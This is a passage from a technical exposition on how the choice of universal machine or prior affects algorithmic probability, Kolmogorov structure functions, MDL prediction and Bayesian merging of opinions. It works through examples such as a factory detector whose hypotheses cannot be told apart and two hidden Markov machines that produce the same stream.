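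However, the walk has no stable long-run frequencies to use as weights, because it can stay forever in an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which Müller constructed. Each Mᵢ reads i bits, returns to an ordinary machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of escaping halves at each stage, so a walk that starts at M₁ has about a 29% chance of never leaving the chain.

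Smaller sets of machines can have stable frequencies. In one of Müller's examples, a particular string of bits always resets the machine to a chosen universal machine, but the result depends on which string and universal machine someone chooses. Müller also proved that if a set of machines has stable frequencies, so does the set obtained by applying any computable one-to-one relabelling to all their outputs. For example, two physicists' descriptions of the same box of gas differ only by a relabelling if one lists the particles' positions before their velocities and the other does the reverse. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because of this ambiguity about names.

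The conclusion goes a little further than the proofs, since someone might have independent grounds for preferring one way of labelling things. The obvious ground is that some labellings are simpler than others, but measuring simplicity requires choosing a machine.

Müller has since taken a different approach. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate his theory that algorithmic probability determines what a person will experience next. The theory's statistical claims are limited to those that hold for every choice of universal machine. The long-run forecasts for a computable source meet that standard, but odds of 1,024 to 1 between two ways of calculating π do not.

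### Averaging over machines

Another option is to include all the machines and use the data to choose among them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young 2026) gives each universal machine a weight and averages their predictors. The result is itself a Solomonoff predictor for some universal machine, because an average of weighted averages is another weighted average. Young also proves the converse, that every Solomonoff predictor is such an average. Averaging therefore yields the same set of possible predictors as picking a single machine, and it still requires an arbitrary choice, now of the weights.

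In the π example, equal weights on U and V give odds of about 2 to 1 for the series program. If V has 90% of the weight, the odds are about 4.5 to 1 for the polygon program.

Young's method does make a difference when a learner sees many separate sequences, because each machine gains weight if it gave high probabilities to the earlier ones. If V describes those sequences more briefly than U does, V gains weight, and so does the polygon program. Evidence about other sequences can therefore shift the odds between two ways of calculating π, even though the digits of π can't. This seems a sensible way for experience to influence a description language. The method still can't decide between U and W, because every sequence has the same probability on both machines.

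Young says one limitation of the method is that it treats hypotheses separately even when they make identical predictions, and suggests that practical versions might merge them. The learner would then have a single hypothesis about the digits, so there would be no odds between the series and polygon programs. Merging would suit a learner used only for forecasting, but the learner could no longer address which algorithm produced the data. It also could not merge every equivalent pair, because by Rice's theorem, which Bédard proves, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes the same function as a given one.

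## Two-part descriptions of a single string

The shortest program for a string has to reproduce every accident in it. For example, a program for a month of temperature readings must include each reading's random error as well as the daily cycle. Two learners might reasonably ignore the errors and ask only whether they agree about the cycle. In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate pattern from accident in a single string, without assuming that a random process produced it. Changing the machine has little effect on how well models of a given complexity can describe the string, but it can change which model is best. Some of the best models contain almost nothing specific to the string.

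### A model and a remainder

In Kolmogorov's scheme, a model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. A two-part description gives a program that lists S and stops, followed by x's position in the list. The program takes K(S) bits and the position takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. The total can't be below K(x) by more than a constant, because a two-part description is one way of printing x. The set S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x if the total is nearly as short as possible:

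K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is a small tolerance. The set containing only x always qualifies, but it puts every accident into the model. The minimal sufficient statistic is the qualifying set with the smallest K(S).

The requirement to list a whole set matters because, if any program could be a model, the short, fixed-length program "run the remainder as a program" would be a sufficient model of every string. *Meaningful Information* avoids this by requiring programs that halt on every input. It also shows that finite sets, computable probability distributions and these programs all give the same amount of structure, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

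One two-part description of a 1,000-bit string with 200 ones and no other pattern gives the number of ones, then the string's position in a list of all 1,000-bit strings with that many ones. If the learner already knows the string's length, the count takes about 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possibilities. The position takes about 717 bits, because about 2^717 strings have exactly 200 ones. The table compares this model with others, leaving out the machine-dependent constant for the program that turns the count into the list.

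| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with at most 250 ones | 2 | 807 | 809 |
| Strings with exactly 200 ones | 10 | 717 | 727 |
| One of 2^100 equal parts of that set | 110 | 617 | 727 |
| The string alone | 727 | 0 | 727 |

A few strings with 200 ones, such as 200 ones followed by 800 zeros, have much shorter descriptions. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows by a counting argument that at most one in 2^m of the strings with 200 ones has a complexity more than m bits below 717. The last three models in the table are therefore all sufficient for a typical string with 200 ones, and the simplest of them is the set of strings with exactly 200 ones.

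Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest remainder available for each model budget α:

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

In the example, the curve drops from 1,000 to 717 over the first ten bits, and then falls by one bit for each bit added to the model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, proved that the curve can take almost any shape, as long as it falls by at least one bit per bit of model, up to logarithmic terms. For some strings it falls at that slowest rate almost to the end and then drops suddenly, so the only sufficient model is essentially the string itself. They also proved that the sets on the curve fit the string about as well as any model of the same complexity can. A set fits well if the string is a typical member, with no simple feature that singles it out.

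### How far a change of machine moves the curve

The size of a set doesn't depend on the machine, so a change of machine affects only K(S). If complexities on machines U and V never differ by more than b bits, any model that fits a budget of α on one machine fits a budget of α + b on the other. Therefore

h_V(α + b) ≤ h_U(α) and h_U(α + b) ≤ h_V(α).

The curve moves sideways by at most b bits. Where it falls by one bit for each extra bit of budget, its height also changes by only about b bits. Where it drops steeply, its height at a given budget can change a great deal, because the drop may come slightly earlier or later.

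With a million-bit string and a 300-bit interpreter, this shift would hardly be visible on a graph. It could matter a lot for the 1,000-bit string, because the model with exactly 200 ones could take 310 bits to describe on V instead of 10. The total would then be 1,027 bits, so writing the string out in full would be shorter.

The minimal sufficient statistic is less stable than the curve. A model's excess, K(S) + log₂|S| − K(x), can change by up to 2b because K(S) and K(x) can move in opposite directions. Suppose b is 100 and the tolerance is 500. On U, a 1,000-bit model of some very long string has an excess of 400, and every model with a noticeably smaller excess takes at least a million bits. On V, the 1,000-bit model may have an excess of 600, which is above the tolerance, and the minimal sufficient statistic may then take about a million bits. The theorem on possible shapes allows such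 strings.

A string's sophistication is the complexity of its minimal sufficient statistic. Some theorists have proposed it as a measure of how much structure the string contains. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) argue in *Two Problems for Sophistication* that many such proposals are unsound and that an objective measure may be impossible. The jump in the example is one reason to take that view seriously.

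### Ties between models

The best set can change even when the curve hardly moves. Suppose one machine's language groups the possible numbers of ones in pairs, including 199 and 200, while another's pairs 200 with 201. Naming a pair takes 9 bits, compared with 10 for a single number. The total is about 726 bits for the set of strings with 199 or 200 ones, 727 for the set with exactly 200, and 728 for the set with 200 or 201. A change of machine can easily reverse differences this small, but all three sets describe the string in nearly the same way, as one in which about a fifth of the bits are ones.

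Other ties involve models with nothing in common. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of a random string of n bits. One model contains all n-bit strings that share its first half, and another contains all those that share its second half. Each model takes about n/2 bits and leaves n/2 bits for the rest of the string. The two halves are independent, so knowing one model doesn't help find the other. Neither model is minimal, because the set of all n-bit strings is already sufficient. But a learner that had to use n/2 bits for its model would have no reason to prefer either half.

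Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the number of ties is limited. Fewer than 2^(c + constant) sets have a total description length within c bits of K(x), because a short program can compute any such set from the shortest program for x. This limit doubles each time c increases by one.

In their survey *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) explain that if the curve drops steeply just before it reaches the minimal sufficient statistic, all the models at the bottom of the drop contain nearly the same information. Short programs can compute each from the others. Two learners on different machines might then choose different sets but still agree under the test of short translation, although the information those models share has little to do with the string.

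### Models built from halting information

We can construct a sufficient model for any string x by running all programs in parallel and listing the strings of complexity at most m in the order they appear. We then write the length of the complete list as a sum of distinct powers of two and cut the list into pieces of those sizes, largest first. The model of x is the piece that contains it. For example, a list of 13 strings is cut into pieces of 8, 4 and 1, so if x is tenth, its model is the set of the ninth to twelfth strings.

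The complete list has roughly 2^m strings. A piece with 2^j strings takes about m − j bits to specify, because a program can find it from the leading binary digits of the list's length. The position of x within the piece takes another j bits. The total is about m, so setting m equal to K(x) gives a model that is sufficient up to logarithmic terms, without requiring a search for patterns in x.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, for every model of x, some model built in this way is at least as good, again up to logarithmic terms. They also proved that where the curve drops steeply at a budget of α, every best model has the same information as a single number, the count of strings with complexity at most α. Anyone who knew this count could run all the programs until that many strings had appeared, and would then know the list was complete. No algorithm can compute such counts in general,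 because they contain information about which programs halt.

Vereshchagin and Shen apply this to restoring an old recording, where the data consist of the original sound plus noise from dust and scratches. Two unrelated recordings whose best models have the same complexity can yield the same halting information. They say this result "looks like a failure", since one might hope that the minimal sufficient statistic would be the original sound.

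The problem affects the 1,000-bit string too. Because "exactly 200 ones" is a simple model, the string must come early enough in the list of strings with complexity at most 727 to fall into a large piece of the list, which takes few bits to specify. That piece is a model that leaves out the number of ones. It ties with the model of exactly 200 ones up to logarithmic terms, and for a string this short those terms may be larger than the 10 bits in question.

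One reply is that strings with complex minimal models don't turn up in practice. Leonid Levin, who proved early results about the structure function, told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he did not believe strings with much information about the halting problem could exist in the world. Vereshchagin and Shen give a theorem that supports this reply. If a random process has a short description, the probability that it produces an n-bit string with no good model of α bits or fewer is at most about 2^(−α) times a power of n. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that nobody can identify a specific string of high sophistication, and attributes this to Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which limits what anyone can prove about the complexity of particular strings.

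However, if the minimal models of real data are nearly always tiny, they leave out much of what people would call structure. Suppose a camera takes a noisy picture of a random pattern of a million bits. The set of noisy pictures of that pattern is a sufficient model. The set of noisy pictures of any pattern is also sufficient and takes far fewer bits to describe, so the minimal model treats the pattern itself as noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives a similar example of two fluids mixing. The swirls look very complex, but a short program with unlimited computing time could reproduce them from random starting data. The paper therefore measures structure for observers with limited computation.

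### Strong models

Nikolay Vereshchagin proposed excluding the unwanted models by restricting how a program may compute a model from the data. The total conditional complexity CT(S|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into S and halts on every other input. A model S is strong if CT(S|x) is small.

The model with exactly 200 ones passes this test because a short program can count the ones in any input string and list all the strings of the same length with the same count. The obvious program for finding a piece of the list of simple strings generates the list until its input appears. If the input is too complex, it never appears and the program never halts.

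Vereshchagin and Shen show that strong models are essentially the classes in simple classifications. For example, counting ones sorts the 1,000-bit strings into 1,001 classes, and the model for x is the class that contains it. A strong model therefore comes with a rule that also applies to other data.

Strong models largely solve the problem of ties. By a theorem in the survey, a short program that halts on every input can compute a strong minimal sufficient statistic from any other sufficient statistic, provided that no much simpler model is nearly sufficient. Suppose two learners on different machines each find a strong minimal model that meets this condition. Changing machines alters each model's excess by at most 2b bits. If the condition still holds with that much extra tolerance, short programs that always halt can translate each model into the other. This agreement is stricter than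 the one between winning programs on two machines, where the translation starts by running the program it receives and so never halts on some inputs.

The survey also gives a string that has a strong sufficient model, but every model of it built from halting information either is not strong or differs greatly from that model in size or complexity. For every permitted shape of structure function, there is a string whose structure function has that shape to within about √(n log n), and for which strong models do as well as models of any kind.

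Some strings have good models but no good strong ones. For example, one string of three million bits has a million-bit model that leaves a million-bit remainder. With a strong model, either the model or the remainder must take about two million bits, even if the program that finds the model may itself be a million bits long.

The test also counts every sufficiently simple model as strong, because CT(S|x), like ordinary conditional complexity, is never much more than the length of the shortest program for S. For the 1,000-bit string, a tolerance of a few dozen bits might admit both the set with exactly 200 ones and the piece of the list of simple strings. The test is most useful when the structure takes many bits to describe.

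*Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) narrows the choice further by considering only classifications that come from a group of symmetries. Two strings belong to the same class if some symmetry in the group turns one into the other. If the symmetries are all the ways of rearranging a string's bits, each class contains the strings with a given number of ones. If they are the invertible linear transformations of the bits, some strings have simple structure that the classes can't capture in a short description. Banerjee shows more generally that any collection of symmetry hypotheses small enough to search misses some simple structure. Choosing the symmetries is therefore another way of choosing a description language.

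Without some restriction, a learner can't search for the best model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that no algorithm can find a minimal sufficient statistic, even approximately, from the string and its complexity. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) replaces K(S) with computable complexity measures. Each measure gives its own structure function, and no invariance theorem guarantees that these functions are close to one another.

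### Forecasting from the best model

A set can also be used to forecast a string bit by bit. The forecast probability that the next bit is a one is the share of the set's strings matching the bits so far that have a one in that position. With the model of exactly 200 ones, this probability starts at 20%. If 90 of the first 500 bits are ones, the other 500 must contain 110, and the probability becomes 22%. The log loss over the whole string is exactly log₂|S|, or 717 bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that a forecaster can also be turned into a set, since there are at most 2^m strings on which it loses at most m bits. Up to logarithmic terms, the structure function therefore also gives the smallest total loss that a forecaster of each complexity can achieve.

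Two models can have the same total loss but assign different probabilities to every bit. For the random n-bit string, the model that fixes the first half predicts each bit in that half with probability 1 and each later bit with probability 1/2. The model that fixes the second half does the opposite. Both have a total loss of n/2 bits.

Milovanov (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning*, asks what a single string x implies about a repetition of the experiment that produced it. A learner that trusts a model S would expect another member of S, but different good models contain different strings. Milovanov therefore takes the union of all the sets whose excess is at most d bits. An alternative method averages over models. It chooses a set at random, with simpler sets more likely, and draws a member from it. Given that this member is x, the method collects every string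 y that the set contains with probability at least 2^(−d). Milovanov proved that the two methods give the same collection of strings, up to a logarithmic change in d. The main step shows that if many models contain both x and y, a simpler model also contains both, so one model accounts for most of the average.

This agreement concerns which strings a plausible model might include, but it doesn't determine how often they would occur. For example, a set could combine the strings with exactly 200 ones and the strings that end in 300 zeros. The second group has 2^700 strings and the first has about 2^717, so adding the second hardly changes the total description length, and all its members count as plausible. But a random draw from the combined set would end in 300 zeros less than once in 100,000 draws.

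For growing sequences, the models are probability distributions, and the best model P minimises K(P) − log₂ P(x), the two-part length with a distribution in place of a set. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that if the true distribution is among the models, forecasts from the shortest two-part description converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Two learners on different machines will therefore converge on the same forecasts if both their model classes include the true distribution.

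Learners that predict from the single best two-part description may take much longer to become accurate than learners that average over all models. For averaging, *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* gives Solomonoff's bound on total squared error as ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true distribution. This is about 7 if the true distribution takes 10 bits to describe. The bound for the single best model is exponentially larger, on the order of 1,000 in this example. A learner that uses one model at a time may have to try and reject many wrong models with shorter descriptions, while averaging doesn't rely on any one of them. Poland and Hutter show that the larger bound can't be improved in general, even for coins of fixed bias. For such coins, however, the expected error on any one toss is still small, roughly 1/n after n tosses.

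The choice of machine therefore matters more to a learner that uses only its best model than to one that averages over its models. If changing the machine adds 10 bits to the description of the true distribution, the bound for averaging rises by about 7, while the bound for the single best model can grow about a thousandfold.

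## Bayesians whose forecasts merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a convergence theorem for Bayesian learners, whether or not their hypotheses are programs. Two people with different priors who watch the same data will come to make the same forecasts, as long as neither rules out anything the other considers possible. But the theorem covers only what they can observe. They may disagree forever about hidden quantities, and a slight doubt about how those quantities affect the data can be enough to cause this.

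### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Let P and Q be two learners' probabilities for endless sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. These events include some that depend on the whole sequence, such as "the long-run share of heads is exactly 1/2". Let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two learners, after n observations, give to any one event in the rest of the sequence. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero with Q-probability 1.

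Absolute continuity can hold in only one direction. Suppose Q is certain that a coin is fair, while P gives equal weight to a fair coin and one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. Q is then certain that their forecasts will merge, but P gives this a probability of only 1/2. If each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, both are certain that their forecasts will merge.

Forecasts can fail to merge even when the learners agree on which finite sequences are possible. If one learner is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads two-thirds of the time, both consider every finite sequence possible. But the first is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 1/2 and the second is sure that it won't, so dₙ is always 1.

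Absolute continuity requires less than dominance. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, describes a sceptic and an optimist who disagree about a coin's bias p. The sceptic's prior has density 8(1 − p)⁷ and the optimist's has density 8p⁷, so before any tosses they give heads probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9. They agree about which events have probability zero, so the theorem applies in both directions. But the optimist gives n heads in a row a probability of 8/(n + 8), while the sceptic's probability falls about as fast as 1/n⁸, so the sceptic doesn't dominate the optimist.

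The proof follows the ratio Zₙ between the probabilities that Q and P gave to the first n observations. Under P, the expected next value of this ratio is always its current value. A quantity of this kind that never goes below zero settles down to a limit Z with probability 1. Absolute continuity ensures that Q's probabilities for whole sequences are P's probabilities multiplied by Z. After n observations, Q's forecasts are therefore P's forecasts reweighted by Z/Zₙ, and

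dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given the first n observations ] / (2Zₙ).

The numerator goes to zero because Zₙ approaches Z, and the denominator has a positive limit with Q-probability 1. Informally, if the two learners' forecasts still differed noticeably, future data would be expected to keep moving the ratio, but the ratio eventually settles. Its limit can differ from 1. For the sceptic and the optimist, the limit is ((1 − p)/p)⁷, where p is now the long-run share of heads. If that share is 0.65, the optimist ends up ahead by about 76 to 1 and keeps that lead because their forecasts have merged.

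Sterkenburg notes that the theorem also applies to a weighted average of all computable sources, because the average gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under any of those sources.

### The whole future and the next toss

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem establishes strong merging, in which forecasts of all future events converge, including events that no finite amount of data can settle. Most decisions don't require this much agreement. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied several kinds of merging because they were interested in repeated games, where players who care less about later payoffs have little use for forecasts of the infinite future. Weak merging requires only that forecasts converge for any fixed number of coming periods. Noguchi (2015) explains in *Merging with a set of probability measures* that this happens exactly when forecasts of the next observation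 converge.

A learner's forecasts can merge weakly with the true probabilities without merging strongly. Suppose Alice starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and the true bias is 0.65. Her forecast of heads on the next toss approaches 0.65. But a uniform prior gives any single value probability zero, so however many tosses she sees, she gives probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.65, even though its true probability is one.

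Even when strong merging occurs, it can be much slower than agreement on the next toss. QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.65. By the end, the sceptic's and the optimist's probabilities for the next toss differed by only about 0.011, but the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event was still 0.23. In this model, that largest difference equals the distance between their posteriors for the bias, because the bias can be calculated from an infinite sequence of future tosses.

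Weak merging is also possible with a much wider range of sources. Noguchi shows that a single prior can merge weakly with every source of independent draws from a fixed distribution, and another with every Markov source, where the probabilities of the next outcome depend on a fixed number of recent outcomes. No prior can merge weakly with every source. Noguchi characterises the learnable sets of sources, those where one prior merges weakly with every source in the set, using rules that sort histories into finitely many classes, for example by their last two outcomes. A set is learnable if and only if there is a countable list of rules in which, for each source in the set and any desired accuracy, some rule eventually groups together only histories that give nearly the same probabilities for the next outcome.

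Miller and Sanchirico argue in *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging* that typical pairs of priors don't merge even weakly. They mean typical among all possible priors, and people with similar training don't choose theirs at random from that space. Still, given this result, absolute continuity is a substantial assumption about how much two learners already have in common.

### A detector and two observers

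If the condition holds, forecasts of observations merge, but this doesn't determine what happens to beliefs about the things behind the observations.

A factory tests its products with a detector that never flags a good item but misses some defective ones. Two observers see only which items the detector flags. It flags each item with probability s × t, where s is the share of items that are defective and t is the detector's sensitivity (the probability that it flags a defective item). The observers consider three hypotheses. The last two columns give their priors.

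| Hypothesis | Share defective | Sensitivity | Rate of flags | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 72% | 2% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 8% | 18% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 20% | 80% |

The first observer's odds between A and B are 9:1, and the second's are 1:9. At the start, the first observer gives a flag a probability of 27.2%, and the second gives it 36.8%. Suppose the detector then flags 48 of the first 200 items, a rate of 0.24. This evidence favours A and B over C by a factor of about 90,000. Even the second observer now gives C a probability of less than 1 in 20,000, and both observers give the next item a 24.0% probability of being flagged.

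The odds between A and B haven't moved, just as the odds between two programs that print the same digits never do. The first observer still thinks the defect rate is probably 40%, and the second still thinks 60%. The difference matters to anyone who buys the items that pass the test, because about 21% of them are defective under A and about 47% under B.

A different kind of observation can settle whether A is true. Suppose someone runs 100 items known to be defective through the detector, and it flags 60 of them. Each flag multiplies the odds for A by 1.5 and each miss divides them by 1.5, so the full test multiplies them by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The second observer's odds for A rise from 1:9 to about 370:1.

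Statisticians call a model non-identified if different values of its parameters give the observations the same distribution. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model with a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1. But the data are uninformative about some quantities, so their posterior distributions are the same as their priors. With an improper prior, the posterior may also be improper, and then it doesn't give usable probabilities.

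To see why, split the parameters into a part φ that determines the distribution of the data and a remaining part ψ. By Bayes' rule,

p(φ, ψ | data) ∝ p(data | φ) · p(φ) · p(ψ | φ).

The data change the distribution over φ but leave p(ψ | φ) as it was in the prior. The marginal distribution of ψ can still change if ψ and φ are dependent in the prior.

For example, suppose an observer starts with independent uniform priors for the share of defective items, s, and the sensitivity, t, and eventually learns that their product is 0.24. The share must then be at least 24%, since the sensitivity can't exceed 1. But the central 90% of the posterior for the share still runs from about 26% to 93%, and further flags won't narrow it. The data never change the observer's distribution for ln s / ln(st), which measures how much of the product's shortfall from 1 comes from the share, on a logarithmic scale.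 That distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 from the start.

### Slight doubts about what a signal means

This problem can remain even if the learners know almost exactly how sensitive the detector is, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. In their model, two people observe the same signals and want to learn a hidden state. If each is certain how often each signal occurs in each state, and the frequencies differ between states in the right way, both learn the state and agree. The paper then adds a little uncertainty about the frequencies.

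One of the paper's examples uses radioactive residue as evidence of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Suppose one analyst expects about 75% of samples to test positive if a country has a programme and about 25% if it doesn't, while a second expects 77% and 23%. Each is 99% sure that the true rate is within half a percentage point of the expected one, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. Before seeing any samples, the first analyst puts the probability of a programme at 1/3 and the second puts it at 2/3.

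Suppose the long-run share of positive samples is 75%. The first analyst expected this share if there was a programme, so their probability that there is one rises from 1/3 to about 99.98%. For the second analyst, 75% is outside the ranges expected with and without a programme, so it falls under the 1% of probability reserved for surprises. That 1% is the same in both cases, so the second analyst's probability of a programme stays at 2/3. Both analysts now give the next sample a 75% chance of testing positive, but they will never agree about the programme. If the share had been 77%, the second analyst would have become nearly certain and the first would have stayed at 1/3. Each analyst therefore expects to learn whether there is a programme and expects the other not to.

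Acemoglu and colleagues prove that any model in which people are certain of the signal frequencies can be perturbed in this way. As the doubt about the frequencies shrinks to zero, each person becomes nearly certain of learning the state, but their disagreement stays above a fixed level.

In this example, an analyst considers a programme less likely when the share of positive samples rises past the expected range. One might object that more positive samples should never have this effect. According to the paper, however, residue at three sites may look like strong evidence of a programme, while residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty instruments. The paper also constructs cases in which more positive samples never count against the programme. Lasting disagreement is still possible in these cases, though no longer nearly certain.

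The sharp-edged ranges in the example are artificial, so it is worth asking what happens with smoother doubts. Suppose each analyst thinks the true rate is the expected one plus an error η/m, where η has a symmetric density f and a large m means little doubt. The first analyst expects 60% positive samples with a programme and 40% without one, the second expects 70% and 30%, and the long-run share is 60%. The second analyst was off by 10 points if there is a programme and by 30 points if there isn't. What matters is therefore the ratio

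f(0.3m) / f(0.1m).

If it goes to zero as m grows, the second analyst also becomes nearly certain of the programme, and the agreement holds. Otherwise, the disagreement remains, however small the doubt becomes.

The answer depends on the tails of f, which determine how quickly large errors become improbable. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio is about 1 in 9 million. The ratio also approaches zero as m grows if the tails are exponential, but it approaches a positive constant if they are polynomial. If f falls off as 1/x², for example, the ratio is 1/9 for every large m, and an analyst who started at 50% never goes above 90%.

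Polynomial tails can arise from ordinary assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues note that someone who expects normal errors but is unsure of their variance can end up with a t-distribution, which has such tails. So the people at risk of lasting disagreement are those who are unsure how large the errors might be. The size of that disagreement also depends on how far apart their expectations are. If the second analyst expected 61% and 39% instead, the ratio would be 1/441, and the remaining disagreement would be about 0.2 percentage points.

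Lasting disagreement may also take a long time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the analysts would agree when they had no doubt about the signals, then for any chosen period, analysts with a small enough doubt will probably be close to agreement for that long before they diverge. A long record of growing agreement about the state therefore does not prove that the agreement will last.

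### When forecasts fix the prior

In some models, a learner's forecasts fully determine its prior. A sequence of coin tosses is exchangeable if the probability of any finite series of results doesn't depend on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, a learner can describe an endless exchangeable sequence as tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and only one prior over that bias gives the learner's forecasts.

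The prior is unique because the long-run share of heads equals the bias with probability 1. Anyone's distribution for the bias must therefore match their distribution for the long-run share, which concerns only observations. One can also recover the prior from forecasts of finite sequences. The probability of n heads in a row is the average of θⁿ under the prior, where θ is the bias, and these averages for all n determine the prior because θ lies between 0 and 1. For Bob's urn, the probability of n reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). This is the average of θⁿ under a uniform prior, so anyone who shares Bob's forecasts and explains them with a coin of unknown bias must have Alice's prior.

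*Exchangeable Processes* shows that a stationary process, one whose probabilities don't depend on when the observer starts watching, is exchangeable if and only if its forecasts depend only on how many times each outcome has occurred. We can therefore check whether the theorem applies by looking at a learner's forecasts.

The theorem fixes the prior only over what can be learned from the draws. The detector's flags are exchangeable, so an observer's forecasts determine the weights on the rates 0.24 and 0.40, but not how the weight on 0.24 is divided between A and B, or whether there is really a coin or an urn.

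### Components that an observer can learn

Many processes aren't exchangeable. For example, the order of sunny and rainy days matters if today's weather usually resembles yesterday's. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, extend de Finetti's idea to such cases. They start from the fact that any process has infinitely many Bayesian representations, each made up of a set of component distributions and a prior over them.

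Their working paper, *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (1997), gives three representations of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, all of which give the same forecasts. In the natural one, each possible bias is a component. In another, the whole process is the only component. At the other extreme, every infinite sequence of heads and tails is a separate component, so a single draw from the prior fixes the entire sequence in advance.

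Jackson and colleagues use two requirements to choose among these representations. A representation is learnable if an observer's forecasts merge weakly with those of someone who knows which component generates the data. The representation whose components are whole sequences is not learnable, because no amount of past data would let an observer predict every toss. A representation is sufficient for prediction if someone who knows the component gains nothing from early observations when forecasting the distant future. The representation with a single component fails this test, because a long run of heads would change that person's forecasts. The representation whose components are biases of the coin meets both requirements.

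The second requirement concerns the distant future so that it allows for processes like the weather. If each day has a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, sunshine today raises the chance of sunshine tomorrow from 50% to 90%, but raises the chance of sunshine 30 days from now only to about 50.06%.

Jackson and colleagues prove that a representation meeting both requirements exists, and is essentially unique, if the process is asymptotically mixing, which roughly means that after enough observations, what happens next carries little information about the distant future. Mixtures of Markov chains satisfy this condition, but a process that keeps introducing new coins with unknown biases and flips each one again and again does not. An observer of that process would keep meeting coins whose biases they hadn't yet learned, so someone who knew all the biases would always forecast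 better.

One can construct the representation from events that don't depend on any finite stretch of data, such as events defined by the long-run share of heads. This generalises how one recovers the prior from the long-run share in de Finetti's theorem, but the components need not consist of independent draws.

"Essentially unique" allows for differences that disappear in the long run. Two representations count as equivalent if they give the same total weight to components whose distant forecasts are close to any given distribution. By this standard, changing an observer's odds between A and B from 9:1 to 1:9 makes no difference, because A and B give identical forecasts of the flags. The hypotheses are learnable in Jackson and colleagues' sense, because an observer eventually forecasts as well as someone who knows which is true. However, the observer never finds out how many items are defective.

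## Hidden-state machines with the same output

In a hidden Markov model, the hidden quantity changes over time, unlike the share of defective items in the factory example. The model moves at random among a set of hidden states and emits a symbol with each move, and an observer sees only the symbols. Models with different states can emit the same stream with the same probabilities. The forecasts determine the smallest model whose next state follows from its present state and the symbol it emits. The model that generates the stream may be smaller than this one, and the forecasts don't determine which model it is.

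### Two machines for one stream

An "echo machine" can generate a stream of zeros and ones in which each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 3/4. It has two states, one for each possible last symbol. At each step, it repeats the last symbol with probability 3/4 or emits the other symbol otherwise, then moves to the state for the symbol it just emitted.

A "one-sided machine" generates the same stream using two different states, Steady and Mixed. It always emits a 1 in Steady, while in Mixed it emits a 0 with probability 3/4 and a 1 with probability 1/4. It goes to Mixed after any 0, and after any 1 it goes to Steady with probability 2/3 or Mixed with probability 1/3.

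An observer who has just seen a 0 knows that the one-sided machine is in Mixed, so the chance of another 0 is 3/4. After a 1, the chance of another 1 is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4, which is also 3/4. Earlier symbols make no difference, so the two machines give the same forecasts after every history.

*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) derives a family that includes both machines. The family contains every two-state machine for streams like this one, where the next symbol depends only on the last. The probabilities of emitting a 0 in each of the two states determine the machine. For this stream, one probability can be anything from 0 to 1/4 and the other anything from 3/4 to 1, so infinitely many machines generate it.

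Someone who could see the hidden states could tell the machines apart. If they saw the one-sided machine enter Steady, they would know that the next symbol would be a 1, and no record of past output could make them certain of that. Ruebeck and colleagues call this extra knowledge oracular information. The echo machine has none, because its state only repeats what the output has already shown.

### Testing whether two machines are equivalent

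Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied how much the output reveals about a chain with four hidden states, two of which always output 0 and two of which always output 1. Such a chain has 12 free transition probabilities. Outside some special cases, the probabilities of eight strings of at most four symbols determine the distribution of the output. Gilbert's later paper of the same title gives formulas for the number of parameters that the output can and cannot identify. For this chain, the output can identify at most eight of the 12.

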